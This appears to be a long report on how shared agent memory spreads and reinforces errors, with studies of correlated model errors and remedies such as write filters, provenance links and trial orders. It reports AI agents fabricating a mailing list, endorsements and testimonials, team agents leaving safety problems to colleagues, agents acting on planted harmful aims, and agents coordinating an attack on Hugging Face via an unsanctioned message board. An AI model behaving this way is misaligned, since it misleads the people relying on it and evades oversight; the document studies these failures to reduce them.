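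Bara tested the effect of ignoring this correlation by having a language model repeatedly extract estimates from invented documents, then combining the estimates with a standard method as if they were independent. The method's range of uncertainty contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same document, because the range had narrowed much more than the evidence justified. The problem went away when the reports drew on enough separate documents.

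A reader generally can't tell from the reports alone whether they share a source, because two agents may write identical reports after seeing different evidence, or very different reports after reading the same page. Bara also tested software that groups similar reports and counts each group once. Changing how the reports were written changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while quadrupling the number of sources changed it by only 0.04.

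Agents can also make the same mistakes without sharing a record. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. By the formula above, the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, and a hundred with the same correlation would provide less than five independent judges would. Errors were even more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. Buying a second vendor's agent to check the first vendor's therefore adds less protection than it seems to.

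### Whether models notice the common source

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested how models respond to copies by showing them 80 false claims about invented people. The table gives the share of claims that each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports from different outlets | The same three, with a note that they are one source |
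|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Copies clearly persuaded Llama and phi4, both small models. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports used different wording. That result may be the most relevant to a company's files, because agents seldom describe something in the same words. When all three copies carried the same outlet's name, Llama accepted none of the claims, which suggests that reports from five departments' agents could be more convincing than five from one agent. Acceptance did not simply rise with the number of copies. With ten copies, Llama accepted 44% of the claims and phi4 accepted 50%.

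Newer models can combine reports very accurately when they have the necessary information. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports from two sources, along with the exact probabilities of error. When the reports from each source were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right answer. When told to count each source only once, they discarded useful evidence, and their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The same instruction helped Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were exact copies. Real records rarely come with error probabilities, so an agent would have to guess how much the reports overlap.

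An agent that recognizes that records overlap may still give them too much weight. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that give too much credit to several publications from the same medical trial. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), groups of agents drew conclusions from a shared feed and accepted a rumor more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or left the decision to a judge who could read the original material.

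### Cases from working agents

The AI Village is a public project in which agents with their own computers pursue long tasks and talk in a group chat. In 2025 four of them were organizing an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file named as if it held the list. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, all four agents then searched for the contacts for four days, although several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Two agents tried to rebuild it from their own mailboxes, and one of the rebuilt lists contained only the agents themselves and the project's help desk. The agents eventually accepted that the list had never existed.

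A later episode involved false corroboration. The charity Heifer International had turned down a tool the agents built, in separate emails to two of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that the charity had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and the agents began citing this endorsement in emails to other organizations. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* recounts that one claimed Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 had received a rejection itself and understood it correctly. Its memory contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim, but its emails came to describe the tool as validated by Heifer and used around the world.

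Sharing probably wasn't the only cause. When the same agents promoted a puzzle game, they invented users and testimonials without a colleague's false claim to prompt them. Both accounts come from the project's organizers, who chose striking examples, and the models are now old. The accounts show that agents can spread and embellish one another's errors, but not how often this happens.

A third case comes from a two-person Japanese calligraphy business that uses about a dozen specialist AI agents. Every agent starts a session by loading its own files and the documents it shares with the others. *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) describes one agent whose status file had turned into a log of its mistakes over about twenty sessions. The agent read this log before doing anything else, and the person supervising it kept noticing that it was hesitant and defensive. The paper argues that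 the log made the agent tentative, which led to more corrections and a longer log.

The firm measured such files at up to 122 kilobytes but did not test whether they changed the agents' behavior. An AI agent from the same system wrote the report, which states these limits. The explanation is plausible because models readily imitate their context, but comparing sessions with and without the log would provide much better evidence.

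The firm's companion report, *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026), describes a correction that failed even though someone had written it down in three places. One outdated notice remained among the files that agents loaded, and they followed it. Correcting a wrong fact requires finding every copy of it, which gets harder as more agents write in more places.

### Why agents leave problems to others

An agent that notices a wrong record could correct it or tell someone, but agents in teams are less likely to do this kind of work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed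 to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the other task, they built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation but also attract views.

The table shows how many percentage points the teams' programs scored below the single agents' programs. For the first task, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and for the second, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

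| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. An organization therefore can't use a model's capability or tests of a single agent to predict how safely a team will act.

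To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had a language model read the agents' transcripts. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Some agents explicitly left the problem to a colleague, while others explained it away or ignored it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

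Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but only 16% of the gap in the news task, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Teamwork caused the gap, since the researchers randomly assigned agents to work alone or in teams, but they didn't assign the three behaviors, so the 84% isn't proof that diffusion of responsibility was the reason.

Group chats and reviews of one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable solution was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone. In most cases, teams that did both wrote programs about as safe as a single agent's. The study covers only Claude models and did not ask agents to maintain a store, but the manufacturer's agents divide their work similarly. For example, a finance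 agent that sees a mismatch between the supplier summary and an invoice can finish its own task without correcting the summary.

### The case that shared records could contribute to catastrophe

Shared records could make a catastrophe more likely by causing many organizations to fail at once. A catastrophe here means very large-scale harm that people can't easily undo, such as the simultaneous failure of hospitals, power grids and payment systems. Suppose each of ten electricity companies has a 1% chance per year of acting on a dangerously wrong maintenance record. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten do so in the same year is one in 100 billion billion. If all ten rely on the same record, it is one in 100. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, so the difference would not show up in an average error rate.

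Electricity companies don't usually share an internal memory store, but their agents might read the same vendor's help article or misread the same manual in the same way. Hossain and colleagues found correlated errors across providers, which makes a shared misreading more plausible.

Organizations could also lose the evidence they need to correct mistakes. If they delete raw logs to save money, and staff stop keeping their own notes, every remaining account may come from the same mistaken summary. The game-playing agents that Liu tested could make up for much of what their notes had lost by reading the full record, but agents can't do this if the record has been deleted.

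The argument is most serious when agents pass on aims their principals would reject. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) reports that later agents acted on harmful or unwanted aims left in memory in 58% of runs when the researchers had given the first agent an explicit aim, and in 18% when they had given it only a set of values. Agents have also coordinated through text outside a planned experiment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluation organization METR, describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

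If these problems occurred together, agents in many organizations could act on the same error or harmful aim, find apparent confirmation in one another's reports, and leave the correction to someone else. The people in charge might have no independent record to show them what was wrong.

### The case against

Organizations keep getting evidence that agents didn't write. Parts arrive or fail to arrive, patients get sicker, and customers complain about bills. Errors large enough to cause a disaster tend to have obvious effects, so a feedback loop would have to keep people from acting on those effects for a long time to cause one. A wrong late rate can go uncorrected for months partly because so little depends on it.

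Competition and audits also bring in outside evidence. A supplier with an undeserved bad rating can sell to other manufacturers, and a company that keeps rejecting good suppliers will pay more than its rivals. Auditors can compare a company's books with bank statements and count the stock in its warehouse. Regulators and insurers can do their own inspections.

Most errors are also reversible. The calligraphy business found about 1,900 failures in roughly 4,000 recorded conversations and described them as ordinary and recoverable. People caught around 60% of them. The count includes only failures that someone or something caught, so more serious ones may have gone unnoticed. Still, the business kept running throughout.

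Several details also make the headline figures on harmful aims less alarming. Das and colleagues induced the aims because current models do not generally pursue them. When the first agent had an ordinary prompt, no later agent carried out the harmful action. The most harmful aims also spread less often, and some later agents recognized and rejected notes containing them.

### Which links have been observed

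These safeguards work only if they don't depend on the records they check. An auditor who reads agents' summaries instead of bank statements could repeat the agents' mistake, and competitors that use the same model may all reject the same good supplier. Reversibility also has limits, since a hospital can't undo a patient's death the way a company can reinstate a supplier.

| Link in the argument | State of the evidence |
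|---|---|
| Several agents act on one agent's error | Observed in the AI Village |
| Agents treat copies as confirmation | Observed in experiments, most clearly with small models |
| Agents in a team leave safety problems to others | Observed in experiments with Claude models |
| Models from different companies make the same errors | Measured for models acting as judges |
| Agents act on harmful aims they find in memory | Observed when researchers induced the aims |
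| Critical organizations fail together because of shared records | Conjecture |
| Organizations lose the independent records they need to recover | Conjecture |

For an expensive mistake to become a catastrophe, both conjectured steps would have to happen while physical evidence of the error kept arriving. Agents' records alone therefore seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They could more plausibly worsen a crisis that started elsewhere. During a widespread power failure, for example, operators might lose crucial hours because every agent they consulted had read the same wrong repair history.

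## Ways to limit the feedback, and their costs

The manufacturer had several chances to stop the mistaken 16% late rate from spreading. Software could have checked the summary before storing it, or tracked which other records relied on it. The purchasing agent could have recounted the deliveries, and a few trial orders could have provided new evidence. Researchers have tested versions of most of these remedies. Some work well, but all have drawbacks, and many rely on a model that may make the same mistake as the agent it is checking.

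### Filtering what agents store

A write filter checks each proposed record and either stores or rejects it. It can store false records or reject true ones, so judging it takes two measurements. *ConsistencyGate* (2026), which proposes such a filter, uses precision (the share of stored records that are correct) and recall (the share of correct proposed records that are stored).

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared filters by simulating teams of six agents that shared a store for six rounds. The researchers decided in advance which reports each agent would see, which were false and which were copies of others. After the last round, another agent answered a question using only the store. If the store held a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, this agent repeated the claim 97% to 99% of the time.

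Each cell in the table gives the percentage of false claims that a filter stored, followed by the percentage of true claims.

| Filter | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model judges each claim | 100 / 100 | 99 / 98 | 33 / 32 | 47 / 44 |
| Rules that discount copied reports | 31 / 13 | 26 / 12 | 12 / 5 | 25 / 11 |
| A rule that requires an authoritative source | 16 / 48 | 15 / 46 | 14 / 13 | 12 / 35 |

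The judge ran on the same model as the agents and could hardly tell true claims from false ones. As judges, Qwen and Gemma stored almost everything. Llama and Claude Opus 5 were stricter, but they rejected true claims at least as often as false ones, which is no better than chance. The rules against copies did worse than chance, probably because many true claims had only one source, while a reworded copy of a false claim could pass as a second source.

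The best filter stored a claim only if it cited a recent source labeled as authoritative and nothing contradicted it. With it, the final agent gave the false answer 6% to 9% of the time, compared with 32% to 47% when the store accepted everything. But the agent never gave the right answer when it had to combine a background fact with a later report. The filter also can't catch a false claim whose source is mislabeled. The manufacturer could use such a rule for late rates, because its software records whether a figure comes from the delivery system or from an agent. But much of what agents usefully learn, such as why a supplier was late, has no authoritative source, so the rule would exclude it.

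Showing a judge more of the original evidence mainly helps it avoid rejecting valid memories. When Liu and Zhao gave three models passages beyond the ones a memory cited, the models admitted 94% to 98% of the valid memories with incomplete citations, compared with 58% to 86% without the extra passages. Two of the three also admitted more unsupported memories.

Comparing a new record with those already in the store can't replace checking it against evidence. In the experiment on invented companies, the gate that Chen and colleagues tested protected whichever value was already in the majority. Li and colleagues also tried Mem0, a memory system that merges duplicates. With Gemma and Llama, it mostly merged new false claims into existing false ones.

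### Keeping raw records and writing rules less often

A distorted record does much less damage when other evidence is still available. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes an experiment that planted errors in an agent's memory of earlier conversations. A distorted memory raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when other records or saved images did.

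Zhang and colleagues found that their agents did better with raw puzzle solutions than with rules. They also let models choose in each round whether to keep solved puzzles, delete them or turn them into rules. These models kept mostly puzzles, wrote few rules, and were about twice as accurate as models that had to write rules every round. Models that couldn't write rules did about as well. When the researchers removed the puzzles and left only the rules, accuracy fell to the level of models without memory.

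An organization that needs rules can update them less often and write separate ones for different kinds of cases. In simulated household tasks, agents that updated their rules batch by batch scored 17 to 38 points lower than agents that wrote them from all the logs at once. Separate rules for each type of task also worked better than one common set. The manufacturer could therefore write purchasing rules once a quarter from the full delivery log, with one set for overseas suppliers and another for domestic ones. The drawback is that the purchasing agent may not get a useful lesson from January until April.

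### Reconciling memory with an unchangeable log

Lam and colleagues combine several of these ideas in the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM) framework, which they proposed in March 2026. It has a working memory that agents can change and an append-only log of raw observations. Software between the agents and their memory checks everything they read and write.

An update enters working memory only if it doesn't contradict a protected set of core facts. When an agent reads, the software retrieves the most similar records, then removes any that the agent has no permission to see and any that are too old. It measures freshness with a weight:

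$$w = e^{-(\Delta\tau/\eta)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the last successful retrieval, $\eta$ sets how long records last, and $\kappa$ sets the shape of the decline. If $\eta$ is 28 days and $\kappa$ is 1, the weight falls to 0.61 after 14 days and 0.37 after 28. If $\kappa$ is 3, the weight is 0.88 after 14 days, the same 0.37 after 28, and close to zero after 56. A high $\kappa$ suits records that stay reliable for a while and then quickly go out of date. But $\Delta\tau$ returns to zero with every successful retrieval, so a wrong late rate that the purchasing agent reads each week would never expire. Measuring $\Delta\tau$ from the date of the latest evidence would avoid this.

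Every $N$ steps, the software also compares working memory with the log and corrects any errors in the memory. Suppose each rewrite adds an error of at most $\epsilon$. After $T$ rewrites, the total error can reach $T\epsilon$ without these corrections, but only about $N\epsilon$ with them, plus any error the corrections leave behind.

In the supplier example, an agent that gives its previous summary a weight of 90% and adds one point of bias each week ends up ten points wrong. If it worked only from the log every fourth week, its error would be 1, 1.9, 2.7 and 3.4 points over the four weeks, then fall back to 1. The error wouldn't reach zero, because an agent that mistakes rescheduled deliveries for late ones will make the same mistake when it rereads the log.

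Lam and colleagues ran no experiments with SSGM, though they list three hypotheses and suggest ways to test them. Their limit on drift assumes that reconciliation works, which is probably the hardest part to achieve. The checks would also slow agents down. Lam and colleagues suggest accepting updates immediately and cleaning them up in the background, but agents could then act on a bad record before the cleanup.

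### Making corrections reach every copy

When an employee corrects the supplier summary, the wrong figure may survive in five departments' files. To find the records derived from the summary, software needs provenance links that show which sources each record used. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) tested memory systems that don't follow such links. After a source had changed or disappeared, 92.4% to 99.7% of agents' actions still depended on the invalid information. The paper's method first takes every derived record out of use, then rebuilds those that still have valid support. It recovered nearly as many records as trying to rebuild them all, with much less work.

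*PACMI* (2026) describes a method that corrects records while keeping the old text. A model checks whether new evidence updates, refines or contradicts an existing record, and software then follows the links and changes the status of the records derived from it. People can still see what information an agent was using at an earlier date. *PLACEMEM* (2026) presents a prototype that extends corrections to search indexes and saved computations.

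Links are especially important when one change implies another that no new record mentions. For example, a longer delivery time should also move a reorder date. *MemDerive* (Gao, 2026) found that four memory systems rarely made such updates. On questions about facts that follow from other facts, all four did worse than a simple keyword search of the history. The same model could reason from the relevant events when it received them, answering 96% of questions correctly.

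Recording the right links is hard. An agent may read 20 records and use one. If software links the new record to all 20, a small correction to one of them could take many sound records out of use. If it links only to the sources that the agent cites, it will miss some, since 26% to 30% of the memories in Liu and Zhao's audit were valid but cited too little. *MemShift* (2026) notes that a list of what an agent read only approximates what a record depends on. It also points out that conventional software benefits from such links because rebuilding a file from the same sources always gives the same result. A model that rewrites a summary, however, may introduce a new error. Links also cannot undo an order that the purchasing agent has already placed.

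### Rechecking a record before using it

In tests on software projects, Chen and colleagues found that coding agents tend to follow a stored solution without reassessing it. To address this, GitHub has Copilot check each note just before using it, on the assumption that facts about code are hard to find but easy to verify. GitHub considered a separate service to clean up the notes in advance, but expected it to be complex and expensive, and agents would still have had to resolve conflicts when they read the notes.

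Each note contains a subject, a fact, a reason for remembering it and citations of specific lines of code. Each session starts with the repository's most recent notes in context, and the prompt tells the agent to open the cited lines before it applies a note. If the code contradicts the note or the lines don't exist, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the note is accurate and useful, the agent can store it again with a new date. The check takes a few read operations and added no significant delay in GitHub's tests.

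GitHub tested the design by planting notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the notes, but gives no figures. These errors were fairly easy to detect, and a harder test would use a note that cites real, relevant lines but draws too broad a rule from them. Li and colleagues tested a different system's consistency check and found that it let false claims through when the cited source supported them.

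In another test, GitHub had agents fill a store with notes while working on old tasks, and deliberately included many notes from abandoned changes. With these notes, the review agent's precision rose by 3% and its recall by 4%. Neither this result nor the higher merge rate among working developers shows how much the checking contributed, because GitHub only compared agents that had notes and checked them against agents that had no notes.

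The method suits records that anyone can quickly compare with their source. The purchasing agent could have a program recount the deliveries behind a late-delivery rate, but it can't look up whether the director still prefers local suppliers. Similarly, according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot uses facts about code only if they pass the check, but relies on its "best judgment" to decide whether a user's preference still applies.

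### Estimating whether a memory will help

An accurate rule can still be wrong for the current task. *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents BEAM, a system that estimates how likely a memory is to help with a particular task. BEAM expresses this estimate as a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Before there is any evidence, both are 1 and every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Evidence that the memory helps increases $\alpha$, and evidence that it doesn't help increases $\beta$.

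This distinguishes a lucky success from a long record. If simple counts set the parameters, a memory that helped in its only use would have $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, for an estimate of 67% with a standard deviation of 24 points. A memory that helped in 97 of 100 uses would have an estimate of 96% and a standard deviation of 2 points. BEAM instead uses a small language model to predict both parameters from the task and the memory, so the same memory can get a high estimate for one task and a low one for another.

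BEAM then draws a random value from each memory's distribution and favors the memories with high values, a technique called Thompson sampling. The values vary more for memories with little evidence, so BEAM sometimes picks them. To find out which memories mattered, BEAM repeats the task, leaving out one memory each time.

On five sets of exam and programming questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 48.2% without memory, 49.5% with the best competing memory system and 53.4% with BEAM. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 48.6%, 52.1% and 54.6%. BEAM also made three attempts at each question and had a judge choose among them, which explains part of its lead. On two of the question sets, it still scored higher than three competing systems given the same number of attempts.

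The method requires extra runs and a reliable signal of success. Exam questions provide both, but a manufacturer can't replay October without one of its purchasing rules. BEAM can also give credit to a memory that made no difference. The score it learns from is

$$y = \lambda\,\frac{1+A}{2} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{R+\bar{R}}{2}$$

$R$ is 1 if the agent succeeded with all the memories and 0 if it failed. $A$ is $R$ minus the result without this memory, $\bar{R}$ is the average result when the agent keeps this memory but loses another, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. If the agent would still have succeeded after losing any one memory, $A$ is 0, $R$ and $\bar{R}$ are both 1, and the score is $1-\lambda/2$, which is above the neutral value of one half unless $\lambda$ is 1. The rule to order early because of a port strike would score well long after the strike, since parts that arrive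 early never cause a shortage.

### Writing guidance for one task and discarding it

The agent with temporary guidance had the highest average success in Wang and colleagues' tests. It could use the retrieved logs directly or turn them into a set of useful actions, a general plan or a list of mistakes to avoid. It usually picked the option that had worked best on similar tasks, but after a warm-up period it chose at random 10% of the time, so it kept learning about the other options.

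The extra writing didn't raise the number of model calls. Averaged over the nine settings, the agent made 9.3 calls per task, compared with 9.5 for an agent that used only raw logs and 10.2 for one that retrieved stored guidance. These counts don't measure the length of each call, and raw logs are long. More logs don't always help. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, success on household tasks rose from 86% with one log to 96% with five, then fell to 91% with ten.

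Discarding guidance means the agent has to work out even a reliable rule again each time it needs it. It also doesn't remove the effects of bad guidance, because the actions that guidance shaped remain in the logs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

### Reserving some orders as tests

The manufacturer can keep collecting evidence about suppliers with low ratings in its records by reserving some orders for them. If it places 1,000 orders a week, each with one delivery, and reserves 5% of them for ten of these suppliers, it gets 50 trial deliveries a week, or five per supplier.

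The estimate of about 260 deliveries to show that 16% is too high depends on how often the company is willing to be wrong. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of rejecting the recorded 16% late rate when that rate is right, and a 20% chance of failing to reject it when the true rate is 10%. With $p_0 = 0.16$ and $p_1 = 0.10$, the standard approximation for a two-sided test gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2 \approx 262$$

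If 30 or fewer of the 262 deliveries were late, the company could conclude that 16% is too high. Collecting that many deliveries at five a week would take a year. Sending all 50 weekly trial orders to one supplier at a time would produce the first answer in just over five weeks, but testing all ten suppliers would still take a year. Larger errors take far fewer deliveries to find. About 33 are enough to tell a true rate of 10% from a recorded rate of 30%.

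If the 16% rating turns out to be right, the test will have led to about 16 more late deliveries than placing the same orders with a supplier that is late 10% of the time. That may be acceptable for a supplier the company might use for years, but not for one that sells it a few boxes of screws.

Software should choose the trial orders at random. A purchasing agent might otherwise give a distrusted supplier only the easiest orders, and the results wouldn't apply to harder ones. The log should also mark which orders were trials, so that analysts can weight the data much as Ensign and colleagues did for police patrols. Starting the trials early helps, since outside evidence did more good at the beginning of the invented-company experiment than the same amount did later.

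Some organizations can run similar tests with little risk. For example, analysts could reopen a random sample of the warnings that a security agent closed as false alarms. But a hospital can't withhold a treatment recommended in its records just to run a test, so it would need an approved trial or evidence from elsewhere.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

Many of these remedies use a model to judge a record, compare it with new evidence or read its sources, and that model may repeat the original error. A second copy of the summarizing agent, given the same delivery log, would probably also count the rescheduled deliveries as late.

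A different model would catch only some of these errors. Let $m$ be the share of false records that each of two models misses and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. The share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

If two models each miss 60% of cases and their errors are independent, both miss the same 36%. With a correlation of 0.21, the average that Hossain and colleagues found among models acting as judges, both miss the same 41%. Two copies of a model that always make the same errors both miss the same 60%.

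Tests against the world and human review have different blind spots.

| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads the record and its sources | Missing sources and direct contradictions | Mistakes it would make itself, and false combinations of true facts |
| A test compares the record with events, such as by running code or counting stock | Wrong figures and outdated facts | Needless rules that do no visible harm, and misread intentions |
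| A person reviews the record | Missing context and misread intentions | Details that a summary leaves out, and errors in records nobody has time to read |

A test can provide information that a model lacks. In *MemDoctor*'s experiments, the system learned that an answer was wrong and had up to five rounds to investigate. It correctly identified where the error arose in 67% of 247 cases and recovered the right answer in 62%. But a test has to measure the right thing. A program that counts late deliveries will repeat the agent's mistake if it compares each arrival with the original date instead of the rescheduled one.

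A warehouse employee may remember that the company moved those deliveries, and only the purchasing director can say whether "local suppliers, all else being equal" justifies paying 15% more. But human review takes a lot of work. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi (2026) tested a filter that is cautious about records whose sources may depend on one another. On 120 proposed records from real agent work, the rate of false records entering the store was 37% under a simpler rule and 3% under the filter, or 11% on cases set aside for testing. However, the filter sent 69% of the proposed records to human review and stored only 45% of the valid ones directly.

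At that rate, a company whose agents propose 1,000 records a week would have to review about 690 of them. At two minutes each, the reviews would take 23 hours a week, and two minutes may not be enough to open the original messages. The company could use programs to check figures such as late rates, leaving people more time for the exceptions and preferences that no program can check.

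## Measuring the loop, and what the law requires

Reviewing hundreds of records a week is worthwhile only if earlier records influence what agents write later, and a company can test this on its own systems. Two useful measurements need only provenance labels, and two others require running agents on a copy of the store.

### Where retrieved text comes from

To find the share of retrieved text that agents wrote, software saves every passage that retrieval added to the context in a sample of tasks, then sorts the passages by author using their provenance labels. If retrieval for an order returned 2,000 tokens, 1,500 from agents' summaries and 500 from the delivery log, the share is 75%. Measuring the agent-written share of the whole store would be easier but could mislead, because retrieval may favor agents' texts, as it favored generated articles in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

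A high share can be harmless, since an accurate summary of last week's deliveries also counts as agent-written. The measured share will be too low if agent-written text is labeled as human-written, as when model-written ticket notes carry an employee's name.

Software can also count the steps from a record to its nearest outside source. For a record $r$ written from sources $s$, the distance is

$$d(r) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } r \text{ is outside evidence} \\ 1 + \min_s d(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

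The March delivery log has a distance of 0, "Two late deliveries, one disputed" has 1, and "Two late deliveries" has 2. Records with no path to any outside source are the ones to check first.

A short distance can be falsely reassuring. Even if an agent takes 90% of a supplier's rating from its previous weekly summary, the new summary has a distance of 1, because the agent also reads the new log each week. The longest chain behind a record is therefore worth reporting too. Logs can mislead too, because agents' decisions shape some of them. For example, the log that seemed to show that early ordering prevents shortages would look like outside evidence, although an agent's rule produced the early orders.

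### Replaying tasks and planting a change

Replaying past decisions shows whether the records affect them. The company takes, say, 200 past orders and has the purchasing agent repeat each one several times with its usual memory, with no memory, and with a replacement memory. The model, instructions and tools stay the same, and the agent can't place real orders. The replacement might be a memory rebuilt from the raw logs, which tests whether the agents' rewriting changes the decisions, or irrelevant notes of the same length, which test whether any extra text would have the same effect.

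Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the company needs a baseline. If two runs with the same memory choose different suppliers for 5% of orders, and runs with and without memory differ for 30%, memory probably accounts for most of the difference. Each run with memory also has to use the store as it was before the order, or the agent may retrieve the result of the decision it is repeating.

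To measure how far a record spreads, the company makes two identical test copies of the store and adds a harmless, recognizable detail to one, such as a note that a supplier uses loading bay 47, which doesn't exist. Agents then process the same new logs and tasks with each copy for several weeks. Each week, software counts the records and decisions that mention bay 47, and a person checks a sample for paraphrases. Any mention in the untouched copy is a coincidence.

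Halfway through the test, the company can delete the original note. If bay 47 keeps appearing in new records after that, correcting a real error only at its source would probably not stop it from spreading. An odd detail may spread more or less easily than an ordinary mistake, so planting several kinds of detail helps.

### Estimating feedback strength from three ratings

If the records contain numbers, Hardt shows how to estimate the feedback strength from only two updates. Under the linear model of retraining, each rating $r$ is a fixed part $s$ plus $b$ times the previous rating:

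$$r_{t+1} = s + b\,r_t, \qquad r_{t+2} = s + b\,r_{t+1}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $s$:

$$r_{t+2} - r_{t+1} = b\,(r_{t+1} - r_t)$$

The feedback strength is therefore the ratio of successive changes. Suppose a supplier's recorded late rate goes from 16.0% to 13.4% and then to 11.84%. The changes are −2.6 and −1.56 points, so

$$b = \frac{-1.56}{-2.6} = 0.6, \qquad s = 13.4 - 0.6 \times 16.0 = 3.8, \qquad \frac{s}{1-b} = \frac{3.8}{0.4} = 9.5$$

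The company can calculate long in advance that the rating should settle at 9.5%. But that may not be the true late rate, because $s$ combines fresh evidence with any bias the agent adds each week. A true rate of 9.5% with no bias gives $s = 3.8$, and so does a true rate of 7% with a weekly bias of one point ($0.4 \times 7 + 1$), so the company can distinguish the two cases only by checking the delivery log.

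The estimate also assumes that nothing else changes. If $s$ and $b$ vary from week to week, the second change becomes

$$r_{t+2} - r_{t+1} = b_{t+1}(r_{t+1} - r_t) + (b_{t+1} - b_t)\,r_t + (s_{t+1} - s_t)$$

and the ratio no longer isolates the feedback. Suppose $b$ stays at 0.6 and the agent adds no bias, but the true late rate falls from 9.5% to 6.5% just before the third rating. That rating will be 10.64%, and the ratio will be 1.06, which looks like runaway feedback when the supplier has simply improved. If the true rate rises to 12% instead, the ratio will be 0.22, and the feedback will look much weaker than it is.

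Chance alone can do this, because with 50 deliveries a week the observed late rate typically varies by about four points. That moves the rating by about 1.7 points, more than the second change in the example. Pooling many suppliers reduces the noise but leaves a bias. An unusually bad second week raises the middle rating, which increases the first change and decreases the second, so the estimate of $b$ tends to be too low.

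Two test copies solve most of this problem. If $r$ and $r'$ are the ratings in the two copies and both agents read the same deliveries, $s$ cancels even if it changes every week:

$$r_{t+1} - r'_{t+1} = b_t\,(r_t - r'_t)$$

If one copy starts at 16% and the other at 20%, with $b = 0.6$, the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4 and then to 1.44, whatever the supplier does. Hardt uses the same subtraction to prove that a model's starting point stops mattering even when conditions never settle, as long as the feedback strength stays below a fixed limit under 1. Agents' wording still varies by chance, so the company should average several pairs.

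### Feedback through decisions

The test copies share one delivery log, so they measure only feedback through text. They can't show what would have happened if the agent with the 20% rating had really placed fewer orders. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for feedback through the world. For a while, software replaces a model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. It gives some groups of cases one prediction and other groups the opposite, then swaps them at regular intervals. If predictions attract more cases of a certain kind, the number of those cases in each group should change with the swaps, whereas there is no reason to expect an outside trend to match them.

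In simulations, the test detected feedback more reliably with longer intervals. It raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without feedback, even though each statistical test used a 1% threshold. A manufacturer could alternate the ratings its purchasing agent sees for a few suppliers and check whether later records change with them. The agent would then be acting on ratings that were deliberately wrong, so this method suits only cheap orders.

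### Why a comparison group matters

None of this shows whether the company would buy better or worse without the agents' memory. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, define the deployment effect of a system as

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(D=1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(D=0)]$$

$Y$ is the outcome, such as the cost of a late part, and $D$ is 1 if the system is in use and 0 if it isn't. The "do" means that someone sets $D$ deliberately, so the formula compares the same cases with and without the system.

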